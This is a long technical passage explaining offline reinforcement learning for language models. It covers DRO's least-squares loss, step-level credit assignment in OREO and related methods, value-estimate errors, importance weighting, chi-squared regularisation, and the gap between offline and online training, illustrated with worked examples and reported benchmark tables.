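A log of only thumbs-downs is harder to use, because lowering the probability of bad responses doesn't determine which others should become more likely. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, 2024) derives a loss that accepts any number of unpaired good or bad examples, including only bad ones. It does this by treating training as probabilistic inference, a long-standing approach in KL-regularised reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes this flexibility to an explicit model of the distribution of bad outcomes.

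## Spreading one score over the steps of a long trajectory

All the losses so far treat a whole response as one action with one log-ratio. That works for short answers, but a model may write thousands of tokens to solve a math problem or call a dozen tools to fix a program. The dataset often records only whether the attempt succeeded.

DRO's gradient gives every token in a response the same weight, the residual of the whole response. Suppose a solution of 2,000 tokens is correct until the model drops a minus sign at token 1,500. The update makes the first 1,499 tokens less likely along with the mistake. Their probability recovers only if they, or text like them, also appear in solutions that reach the right answer. With unlimited data these effects balance out and DRO still finds the optimal policy, so treating the response as one action increases the data needed but doesn't change the goal.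 Working out which steps were responsible for the score is the credit assignment problem, and one approach is to assign a value to every intermediate point in the response.

### The condition for a single step

Call the prompt plus everything written so far a prefix, s. From s the model takes a step a, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or a tool call, and arrives at a longer prefix s′. V* extends naturally from prompts to prefixes:

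V*(s) = τ log E_ref[ exp(r/τ) | s ]

The average is now over the reference policy's completions of the response from s. The resulting value is the old V* when s is the bare prompt and the score when s is a finished response.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each complete response by exp(r/τ) and rescales. To find how likely it is to take step a from s, add up these products for all responses that begin with s′, and divide by the same sum for all responses that begin with s. The first sum equals the reference probability of reaching s′ times exp(V*(s′)/τ), and the second has the same form with s. Therefore

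π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(V*(s′)/τ) / exp(V*(s)/τ)

and taking logarithms gives

V*(s′) − V*(s) = τ log [ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

A step should become more likely if it raises the value and less likely if it lowers it. (If the step earns a reward of its own, that reward goes on the left side, and the values count only rewards still to come.)

Adding up these equations over all the steps of one response cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves r − V*(x) on the left and τ times the log-ratio of the whole response on the right, which is the equation behind DRO.

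### The three responses as a tree

Suppose the model reaches A, B and C in two stages. It first goes left, which leads to A, or right, each with reference probability 0.5. After going right, it chooses B with probability 0.6 or C with probability 0.4, so the three responses keep their old probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At τ = 1, the value after going right is log(0.6 e¹ + 0.4 e²) = 1.523.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Change | Reference probability | Optimal probability |
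|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to A | 1.027 | 0 | −1.027 | 0.5 | 0.179 |
| Right | 1.027 | 1.523 | +0.496 | 0.5 | 0.821 |
| B, after right | 1.523 | 1 | −0.523 | 0.6 | 0.356 |
| C, after right | 1.523 | 2 | +0.477 | 0.4 | 0.644 |

B consists of a good step followed by a bad one, and their log-ratios nearly cancel, leaving −0.027 for B as a whole. With a whole-response loss and the correct V*, a record of B therefore barely changes the model. With step values, the same record can train the model to go right more often and then to choose B less often.

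### Path consistency and trajectory balance

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proved a version of the step equation before it was used on language models. In that version, the objective rewards entropy, or randomness, instead of penalising distance from a reference policy, which amounts to using a uniform reference policy. The paper showed that the equation holds along any sequence of actions, whichever policy chose them, and that a policy and value function that satisfy it everywhere must be optimal. Its algorithm, path consistency learning, takes stretches of d steps and minimises the squared difference between the equation's two sides. With d = 1 it checks single steps, and with d equal to the full length it does what DRO does. *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the entropy with relative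 entropy, another name for the KL divergence.

Path consistency learning matched or beat two standard algorithms on a decision tree 20 levels deep and on tasks such as adding numbers digit by digit. But it collected new attempts throughout training, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work on a fixed log.

A second line of work arrived at the same loss from a different problem. Generative flow networks learn to build objects, such as molecules or strings, with probability proportional to a positive reward R. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss on the complete sequence of actions. For text, which a model writes in only one order, it is

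( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²

If R(y) is π_ref(y|x) exp(r/τ) and Z depends on the prompt, multiplying the loss by τ²/2 gives exactly DRO's loss for one record. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) proves the corresponding result for partial sequences, where the factor is again the square of the regularisation strength.

This field moved in the opposite direction, from single steps to whole trajectories. Whitammer and colleagues objected that step-level losses spread credit slowly. If the only reward comes after 1,000 steps, a one-step loss first corrects the value just before the end, then the one before that, and so on back to the start. Their whole-trajectory loss trained faster in their experiments. But *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) points out that this loss can have a large variance, because it combines everything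 that happened along the trajectory.

### How OREO assigns credit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, chose something in between. Their method, OREO, applies the condition from every prefix to the end of the response. Writing ℓ_i for the log-ratio of token i, the residual at token t is

δ_t = r − V(s_t) − τ Σ_{i≥t} ℓ_i

The value network minimises the average of δ_t² over all tokens. The policy minimises the same quantity with one change: at token t, the gradient passes only through ℓ_t and treats the later log-ratios as fixed numbers. Otherwise the last token would receive a gradient from every residual in the response and the first token from only one. OREO also adds a small KL penalty at each prefix to stabilise training. (The paper once prints the condition with the sum starting a token too late, but the losses are correct.)

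The next table compares the weight that three losses give to each step of the tree at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, assuming the values are already correct.

| Record | Whole response (DRO) | OREO | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.027 | −1.027 | −1.027 |
| B, first step | −0.027 | −0.027 | +0.496 |
| B, second step | −0.027 | −0.523 | −0.523 |
| C, first step | +0.973 | +0.973 | +0.496 |
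| C, second step | +0.973 | +0.477 | +0.477 |

OREO doesn't credit B's first step immediately, because at first it still evaluates that step by B's final score. Once the second step reaches its target log-ratio of −0.523, subtracting that value from the residual raises the first step's weight to 0.496. OREO therefore assigns blame near the end of a response first, then adjusts the credit for earlier steps as the later ones settle.

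### What the OREO experiments found

For mathematics, Wang and colleagues used the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, about 7,500 each. With the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they sampled ten solutions per problem and scored correct ones 1 and the rest 0. With DeepSeekMath 7B, they sampled 16 and kept at most four correct and four wrong ones. They set τ to 0.03. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

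| Training | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO is ahead of the next best method by 2.0 to 2.4 points in every column. Any one of these gaps could be partly luck, but their consistency is encouraging. The comparison with KTO is less informative because KTO may have trained too little. Its learning rate on the smaller model was a hundredth of OREO's, and its accuracy hardly differs from the starting model's.

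The researchers also tested OREO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on five attempts at each training task. In familiar rooms, OREO succeeded in 80.7% of tasks and rejection sampling in 79.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 140. In unfamiliar rooms, OREO reached 79.1%, against 69.4% for DPO and 68.7% for rejection sampling. Wang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to learning from failed attempts, which rejection sampling throws away. That is plausible, but DPO also learns from failures and did much worse than OREO in both settings.

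None of these tests includes DRO. The closest substitute is a variant of OREO that applies the policy's condition only at the start of the response. It did worse than the token-level version, which supports the case for step values. However, the study used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and this test used only the smallest of them. A third variant, which treated each line or sentence of reasoning as one step, did about as well as the token-level version and slightly better on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that token-by-token values are noisy, so there may be little to gain from dividing a response more finely than its natural steps.

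The token-level method DQO provides more indirect evidence. It beat DRO on every measurement in Ji and colleagues' tests, and its loss is identical to OREO's apart from a few additions to each. When Wang and colleagues reproduced DQO with the Qwen model, it solved 75.1% of GSM8K and 49.4% of MATH, less than OREO but close to or above the other baselines on GSM8K.

### What the value network learned

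If the step equation held exactly, the change in value over a step would equal τ times the step's log-ratio. Wang and colleagues show two examples in which it doesn't. In one, the model writes a wrong sum, "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80", and the value drops from 0.816 to 0.385. To match this drop at τ = 0.03, the policy would have to make the step more than a million times less likely, but the step's log-ratio moved far less than that. In the second example, from MATH, the value network rated the correct step above the wrong one, while the policy's log-ratios ranked them in the opposite order.

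The network also seems not to have learned V*. At τ = 0.03, a prefix from which the reference policy succeeds only one time in ten has a V* of 0.931, while a V* of 0.385 would mean about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The value network fits the average of the score minus τ times the remaining log-ratios. As long as the policy stays near the reference, this is roughly the average success rate from that point, which is a much more plausible reading of 0.385. In practice, OREO may work more like a method that uses the mean score as its threshold at every prefix.

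A rough success estimate is still useful for choosing among next steps at test time. Wang and colleagues let the model propose several steps, scored each with the value network, and continued from the best. Keeping seven partial solutions at a time, with seven continuations of each, gave relative accuracy gains of 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on MATH over ordinary generation. In ALFWorld, choosing the best of five proposed actions gave most of the available improvement. DRO's value network can't rank next steps this way because its only input is the prompt.

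### How errors in step values spread

Learning step values brings back the problem of having one response per prompt, and makes it worse. Even when a prompt has ten scored solutions, a 200-token prefix usually occurs in only one of them, so the value network can memorise that solution's score. OREO depends on the network generalising across different partial solutions that are in a similar position. Search with the value network improves results on test problems, which is good evidence that it generalises to some extent, because a network that had only memorised training solutions would not help on new problems.

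An error in the value estimate at one prefix mostly affects the choice that leads to it. If the network estimates the value after going right as 1.2 instead of 1.523, and the policy sets its odds according to the values, the probability of going right falls from 0.821 to 0.769. The choice between B and C doesn't change, because the error shifts both by the same amount. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) makes a related point about a broad class of off-policy updates without importance weights over the whole trajectory. Such an update leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if it combines a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the optimal value.

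Errors accumulate when a method bootstraps, meaning that it learns each value from the next one. If every estimate is too high by 0.001 relative to the one after it, the value at the start of a 1,000-token response is too high by 1, which is the full difference in score between a right and a wrong answer. OREO avoids this accumulation by comparing the value of every prefix with the actual score, but its training signal is noisier at early tokens because their residuals include everything that happens later in the response.

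Tool use adds randomness from outside the model. *TRACE* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't write a tool's output, so the output contributes no log-ratio and training shouldn't adjust its probability. But it can still decide the outcome. If a search happens to return the right page, the final score is higher than the model's own choices would explain. With only one value per prompt, that luck acts like an error in the threshold for every token after the search, and offline such errors bias the policy. A value network that reads the search result can account for the luck. Even then, Nachum and colleagues warn that their squared error is biased in a random environment when it is computed from single outcomes.

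Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the case in which the score is a noisy sum of hidden rewards, one for each of H steps. Given good coverage, the number of trajectories needed for a fixed error grows as H⁴, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. One factor of H comes from seeing a single score instead of a reward at each step. Since the total reward can be as large as H, keeping the error to a fixed fraction of it takes four times as many trajectories when the number of steps doubles. Their bound also includes errors from imperfect value functions, which grow with H too.

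Learning takes much more data if a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, as in a proof. Ren and Xie show that some such problems require on the order of 2^H trajectories for H steps, or about a million for 20 steps. If the logging policy gets each step right half the time, only about one 20-step attempt in a million succeeds, and the failures all have the same score. This worst case assumes no regularisation and no prior knowledge, and a language model that can already recognise a sensible step starts from a far better position.

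Some evidence also suggests that step values aren't always needed. Brantley and colleagues used A*-PO, which uses a single value per prompt, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. It averaged 21.57% on four sets of competition problems, against 21.52% for PPO with its value network. But A*-PO trains on-policy, so if it wrongly discourages a good step, later attempts can reveal the error, which isn't possible when a policy is trained on a fixed log.

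### Agents trained on logged trajectories

The older offline methods for multi-turn tasks train value functions without DRO's least-squares link to the policy. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the two most popular. One predicts the total future reward from each state and action and makes actions with high predictions more likely. The other, ILQL, bootstraps from one step to the next and uses a lopsided squared loss that penalises low guesses more than high ones. In the tree, penalising low guesses nine times as heavily would give a value of 1.857 after going right, compared with a plain average of 1.4 and a V* of 1.523. The estimate leans towards the best logged outcome, even when other outcomes are more common. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this approach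 to single logged steps, so it can learn without processing whole trajectories.

Real logs of tool use often have no score. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, let the model Qwen3-32B explore GitHub, Notion and a PostgreSQL database and kept the trajectories without checking whether they had succeeded. A language model then read the tool calls and results and wrote a new instruction describing what each trajectory had achieved. An action's credit is the amount by which the action and its result raise the log-probability of that instruction. Like step values, these credits add up exactly to the trajectory's total because each measures the change from before a step to after it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the trajectories, using the credits as weights.

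| Tasks completed (%) | GitHub | Notion | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| Fine-tuning on all trajectories | 14.2 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 17.8 | 0 | 19.0 |
| AgentBrew | 21.4 | 14.2 | 23.8 |

The percentages fit test sets of 28, 28 and 21 tasks, in which case AgentBrew completed 15 tasks, rejection sampling 9 and the starting model 7. (The paper gives AgentBrew's average as 18.2%, but its three columns average 19.8%.) AgentBrew improved on all three applications, but these counts are very small. The method also sets negative credits to zero, so it ignores bad actions instead of explicitly making them less likely. An informative action isn't necessarily a good one either, because the credit measures how well an action explains the outcome, not whether the outcome was desirable.

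Most other recent work on step credit collects new trajectories during training. It usually tries to fix a weakness of GRPO, which gives every action in a trajectory the same credit when only the final outcome has a score (*RELACE*, 2026). *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a network to predict success from each point in a trajectory, and gives step credits less weight where the prediction is unreliable. This weighting would suit fixed logs, where some prefixes have many similar neighbours and others have none.

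When every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are equal, so a value function fitted to them should give every prefix the same value and can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) handles this case by using a ready-made model to judge each step, without training it on the task. Someone with a log full of failures could do the same, but the credit would then come from the model's judgments of the steps and not from the scores in the log.

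## When the logged responses differ from what the policy now writes

The log stays fixed while training changes the policy, so after a few thousand updates the policy may write responses quite unlike the logged ones. If the logged responses came from another model or from people, they may have differed from the policy's from the start. Most reinforcement learning methods need a correction for this mismatch. DRO's squared loss needs none if the log contains every response and V is right, but in practice neither condition usually holds.

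Policy-gradient methods improve an average over the policy's own responses, so they need importance weights, π/μ, when the responses come from a logging policy μ. DRO instead trains the policy to satisfy an equation, r − V* = τ log(π/π_ref), which the optimal policy satisfies for every response, whichever policy wrote it. The mix of logged responses determines how much each error counts, but the optimal policy has zero error on every response, so it minimizes the loss under any mix.

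A simpler method without weights makes each logged response more likely in proportion to its score. It converges to a policy proportional to μ times the score, so its result depends on the log. In the running example, if the log contains 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, the same proportions as the reference policy, this method gives B a probability of 0.43 and C 0.57. If the log contains 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, it gives B 0.6 and C 0.4, although C has the higher score. DRO with an accurate V reaches the same policy from both logs, with probabilities of 0.179 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.529 for C.

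### Why V is not optional

In on-policy methods such as A*-PO, V affects only the noise in the update, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Richemond and colleagues point out that this does not hold off-policy, so removing V biases the update.

In the small model with one adjustable logit per response, the average of ∇log π over the logged responses is μ − π. Suppose those responses came from the reference policy, the trained policy is optimal, and we then remove V. Every residual rises from 0 to 1.027, and the next update changes the logits in proportion to 1.027 × (μ − π), which is +0.330 for A (the worst response), +0.008 for B and −0.338 for C (the best). A V that is too low therefore adds a pull towards the log's proportions, much like ordinary fine-tuning on the logged text, while one that is too high pushes the policy away from them.

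The next table shows where training ends if V stays fixed, with τ = 1 and a log from the reference policy.

| Fixed V | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.332 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.307 | 0.336 | 0.357 | 1.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.322 | 0.453 | 1.23 |
| 1.027 (V*) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.117 | 0.211 | 0.671 | 1.55 |

*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* analyses this pattern for training on responses from an older copy of the policy, which also serves as the reference. Setting V below V* gives a cautious policy, and setting it to V* gives the optimal one. Setting V above V* moves the policy further than the objective recommends and makes it more prone to entropy collapse, in which it keeps giving the same few responses. Aiming for exactly V* is fragile because a small overestimate can cause this excessive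 movement.

According to the paper, estimating V* from a small group of responses, as A*-PO and OAPL do, puts the target in the aggressive regime if the estimate and training use the same τ. This would explain why both methods use a larger τ for the estimate. The paper proposes setting V to the group's mean score minus τ, which always gives a cautious target. In the example, this makes V −0.3, the first row of the table. The paper reports that this choice was less sensitive to τ than OAPL and more stable when the responses came from much older copies of the policy. However, it improves the policy less in each round, which matters more for someone with a fixed log and only one round.

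### A penalty that matches the KL divergence only on-policy

DRO's gradient contains the squared log-ratio where other methods have a KL penalty. Write ℓ for the log-ratio. The gradients of the two penalties are

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ ℓ ∇log π ]

½ ∇E_μ[ ℓ² ] = E_μ[ ℓ ∇log π ]

The squared penalty and the KL penalty are equal when the distribution of logged responses, μ, matches the current policy, π. When μ and π differ, the squared penalty restrains each response according to how often it appears in the log, while the KL penalty restrains it according to how often the policy generates it.

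For the optimal policy and a log from the reference policy, the two penalties pull on the logits as follows:

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | +0.242 | +0.102 | −0.344 |
| Squared log-ratio on the log | +0.455 | −0.087 | −0.368 |

The squared penalty pulls much harder on A, which makes up half the log, and pushes B the opposite way. This does no harm at the optimum, because the score term has the same bias there and cancels it exactly. But the policy takes a different path to the optimum under each objective, so stopping a run early can produce a different policy. The difference also matters if the log is incomplete.

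Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, measured the agreement between the two gradients in an example with four possible actions. The actions had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and scores of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. With strong regularisation, the gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. As the regularisation strength fell towards 0.05 and the policy moved further from the reference, the agreement dropped quickly, and at some settings they pointed in partly opposite directions.

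Their analysis concerns pairwise losses, in which the squared penalty applies to the difference between two log-ratios. For responses written by the reference policy, its gradient is

2 E_ref[ ℓ ∇log π ] + 2 KL(π_ref ‖ π) E_ref[ ∇log π ]

Gradient descent moves against both terms, and moving against the second lowers the probability of the logged responses as a group. This effect gets stronger as the policy drifts. DRO has the same term when its value network is optimal for the current policy, because its loss is then the variance over the responses to a prompt, which for two responses is a pairwise loss. The scores determine where the lost probability goes if the log covers every possible response, but otherwise some of it can go to unscored responses.

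### How an error in V reaches the policy

The value network is never exactly right. Proposition 1 in the DRO paper bounds the damage. Suppose V is fixed at some wrong value and training finds the policy π_V that minimises the loss. Then, for every response,

| log [ π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x) ] | ≤ (2/τ) max_y | ( V^π(x) − V(x) ) ( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

where V^π is the best V for the policy π_V, the average over the log of the score minus τ times the log-ratio. The proof has four steps.

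First, consider moving a little probability from one response to another. At the minimum this can't reduce the loss. A small increase in π(y) changes the loss by −τ μ(y) δ(y)/π(y) per unit, where δ is the residual, so μδ/π must equal the same number k for every response. Averaging δ = kπ/μ over the log gives k, because the probabilities π sum to one. But the average residual is also V^π − V. Therefore

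δ(y) = ( V^π − V ) π_V(y)/μ(y)

The minimum thus leaves the largest residuals on responses that the policy gives much more often than the log does.

Second, replace the score in the residual by V* + τ log(π*/π_ref), which is the condition for the optimal policy. This gives

τ log [ π_V(y)/π*(y) ] = V* − V − ( V^π − V ) π_V(y)/μ(y)

Third, average this over the log and subtract the result, which removes the unknown V*:

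τ log [ π_V(y)/π*(y) ] = τ E_μ[ log(π_V/π*) ] + ( V^π − V )( 1 − π_V(y)/μ(y) )

Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so π_V can't be above π* for every response or below it for every response. The average on the right therefore can't exceed, in absolute value, the largest absolute value of the last term. Adding the bounds on these two terms gives the factor of 2, and dividing by τ gives the bound on the log-ratio itself.

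The log's proportions matter only when V differs from V^π, because the bound is zero when the two are equal. The next table gives the probability of C after training with each of three values of V. C becomes rarer in the log, while A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3.

| Share of C in the log | V = 0.7 | V = 1.027 | V = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.453 | 0.529 | 0.671 |
| 1% | 0.357 | 0.529 | 0.705 |
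| 0 | 0.347 | 0.529 | 0.706 |

At V = 0.7 the target probabilities for A, B and C sum to 1.387, so the policy cannot meet all three. When C makes up 20% of the log, all three responses miss their targets. When C makes up only 1%, missing its target adds very little to the loss, so nearly all the excess comes out of C's probability. At V = 1.5 the targets sum to less than one, and nearly all the leftover probability goes to C.

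The bound is loose. For V = 0.7, it allows a log error of 0.54 in the first row of the table and 1.40 in the second, while the largest actual errors are 0.23 and 0.39. It is also hard to use before training, because it depends on the policy that training will produce. It is mainly useful for identifying π/μ as the quantity that amplifies errors in V.

### Responses missing from the log

If C never appears in the log, π/μ is infinite and the bound says nothing. As in the earlier example of such a log, any V above 0.274 then fits perfectly. Each choice of V amounts to a guess about the score that C would have received:

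| V | A | B | C | Implied score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.495 | 0.202 | 0.51 |
| 1.027 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.110 | 0.822 | 3.41 |

The starting point of training, not the data, determines which of these guesses the model ends up with. In the small model, with equal learning rates and very small steps, starting from V = 0 gives V ≈ 0.47 and a probability of about 0.18 for C. Starting from V = 2 gives V ≈ 0.62 and a probability of about 0.29. Neither probability is close to the optimal 0.529, and the first run makes the best response slightly less likely than before training.

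A method does better here if its V* is known in advance. With V fixed at 1.027, C gets exactly the right probability even though it was never logged, because the three probabilities must sum to one. QRPO is such a method, since its V* is a known constant. The advantage is smaller for a real prompt, where billions of responses are missing from the log and the constraint fixes only their total probability. How that total is divided among them depends on how the network generalises. If the log contains mostly poor responses, the correct total for the rest is close to one, and training could in principle meet every target by moving nearly all the probability to unscored text.

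### Small τ and uncontrolled drift

Matrenok and colleagues observed this kind of drift in their QRPO experiments. When the training responses come from the reference policy, the share that should gain probability shrinks from 23% at τ = 0.1 to 5% at τ = 0.01 and 1% at τ = 0.001, and training lowers the probability of the rest. In these runs, the average probability of the training responses fell at every τ from 0.0001 to 0.1.

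The researchers also trained QRPO on a dataset built for pairwise methods, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. QRPO treats the two as unrelated records, so the researchers used the labels only to track how the probabilities of better and worse responses changed. The chosen responses had an average rank of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At τ = 0.1, the average target log-ratios are therefore about +1.4 and −3.2, and the chosen responses did become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The chosen responses became less likely at first, which the researchers attribute to the larger push on the rejected responses also lowering the probability of similar text. At τ = 0.01, the average targets are about −4.4 and −50. Both groups became less likely at all settings of τ from 0.0001 to 0.01.

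When training lowers the probability of every logged response, some responses outside the log must become more likely. This sometimes helps. If training lowers the probability of bad responses more than that of mediocre ones, the network may generalize by making even better responses more likely. Matrenok and colleagues got their best results on general chat at τ = 0.0003. At that setting, the threshold is about 0.998, and a response of median quality would have a target log-ratio of around −1,700. Training can't get close to that target, so the result depends heavily on when training stops.

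They report that models trained with small τ improved rapidly and then degraded sharply, probably because uncontrolled changes accumulated. The explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately. They also warn that a narrow benchmark can hide the damage. For example, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score on a chat benchmark might choose a model that has become worse at programming. They recommend a larger τ and several rounds for training on many tasks at once.

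### Importance weights and their variance

Importance weights can restore the match with the KL penalty. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by π/π_ref for both responses. These weights are correct only if the reference policy wrote the data, because π_ref stands in for the logging policy. They prove that the weighted loss then equals, on average, the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy, and that its squared penalty has the same gradient as the KL divergence. In their four-action example, the weighted gradient stayed close to the KL gradient at every regularisation strength.

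As a useful side effect, the weights stop training from further lowering the probability of a bad response once it has become very unlikely, because its weight is then close to zero. Without weights, a loss with no finite target can keep lowering that probability long after the policy has stopped producing the response.

Weighting the records increases variance. As a rule of thumb, the number of records divided by their average squared weight is the number of unweighted records they are worth. For the optimal policy in the example and a log from the reference policy, the average squared weight is 1.75, so 1,000 weighted records are worth about 570 unweighted ones. That loss is modest, but it can be much larger for long responses because the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' weights. If the average squared weight is 1.05 per token and the tokens are independent, a 200-token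 response has an average squared weight of 1.05^200, or about 17,000, and a million such records are worth about 58 unweighted ones.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the constant, which would set a minimum instead, so it looks like a misprint.) A low cap makes training steadier but restores part of the original bias. They report that quality declined less late in training with capped weights, especially when regularisation was weak.

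*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) limits the importance weights differently for good and bad responses. The policy most needs to learn the good responses it rarely gives, but full importance weights would almost remove them from training, while bad responses it rarely gives need no further attention. The paper reports that its method, TOPR, stays stable without any KL penalty and works on a completely fixed log, and that learning from failures as well as successes raised accuracy on test problems.

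They also found that the baseline matters more than its usual role suggests, because it determines the effective composition of the dataset when the data includes negative examples. This is another form of the bias from V. With scores of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0.1 gives each success nine times the weight of each failure, while a baseline of 0.9 does the reverse.

No weighting scheme helps with responses missing from the log, because they have no scores to weight. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the two policies can produce the same responses, but a finite log can still omit some of them.

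### A penalty that grows faster

If some scores are wrong or the log covers some responses poorly, a developer may prefer a regularizer that penalizes large changes more heavily. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak to prevent overfitting in offline training. They replace it in DPO with a penalty based on the χ² divergence by changing one line of the loss.

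A small calculation shows why this might help. Suppose the reference policy gives some odd response a probability of one in a million, the score of that response is mistakenly 2, and all others score 0. At τ = 0.1, the KL-regularised solution multiplies its probability by up to e^20 relative to the others, so the optimal policy gives this response 99.8% of the time. Now add τ/2 times the χ² divergence to the penalty. The solution satisfies

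log ρ + ρ = r/τ + constant, where ρ = π/π_ref

For a large score, ρ now grows roughly in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. The odd response becomes about 18 times as likely, but its probability is still only about 18 in a million.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method needs only single-policy concentrability, meaning that the data must cover the responses of the one policy to be matched. Without this kind of caution, guarantees typically require coverage of every policy that training might reach. The single-policy requirement is much more realistic for a log, but the developer can't check whether it holds because the policy to be matched is unknown.

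The penalty limits a high-scoring response in the same way whether the score is a mistake or the response is a real discovery. If the one-in-a-million response were a correct proof, the same formula would hold its probability at 18 in a million. The penalty also measures distance from the reference policy, so it protects against poor coverage only to the extent that the log resembles that policy's output. Least squares with a V that is too low, such as the mean score, has a related effect, but it limits responses relative to the log, so the effect is strongest on responses that are rare there.

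### Refreshing the reference and the data

Collecting new responses fixes the coverage problem directly, because they come from the current policy. Matrenok and colleagues recommend training at a moderate τ, making the new policy the reference, collecting responses from it and repeating. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/τ), so N rounds reach the same optimum as one round at τ/N.

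In the example, one round at τ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. A second round gives 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, the same as a single round at τ = 0.5. But a sample of ten responses from the original reference policy lacks C about one time in ten, while a sample of ten from the policy after the first round lacks it less than one time in 1,800. The second round therefore relies much less on guesses about C. Matrenok and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 models as an example of this practice. Meta trained them with several rounds of DPO at τ = 0.1, using a new reference model and new responses each time.

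This approach needs a way to score the new responses. For mathematics or code, an automatic check can do this easily. When the logged scores come from user clicks, the developer has to either train a reward model, which introduces its own errors, or show users responses from each intermediate policy and wait for their ratings.

The new responses don't have to come from the very latest policy. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, OAPL waits a fixed number of training steps between updates to the copy of the policy that generates responses. At each update it discards all older responses, so that each estimate of V* uses responses from one policy. The paper reports that training still worked when the copy lagged by more than 400 updates. OAPL beat a version of GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and it matched the programming model DeepCoder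 with about a third as many generated responses. The mathematics results average the highest accuracy reached in each of three runs, which probably makes both methods look better than they are. They still suggest that least squares works with quite old data, as long as the data is replaced from time to time.

### How large the gap is

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of fresh responses most directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Working at Meta, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy that wrote the responses. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and on held-out problems from NuminaMath, the source of the training problems. It also gives results on two tests of following general instructions,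 AlpacaEval and the harder Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
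| DPO, update every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline training achieved a little over half the improvement of online training on MATH500, but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. Occasional updates closed nearly all of the gap in math. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than how old the responses were.

These experiments used pairs, and nobody has published the same comparison for DRO. They also tested a mild mismatch, since even the oldest responses came from the same model the training started from. Responses logged from other models or from people could differ far more from what the policy writes. The study used a single starting model, so the size of the gap may be different for other models.

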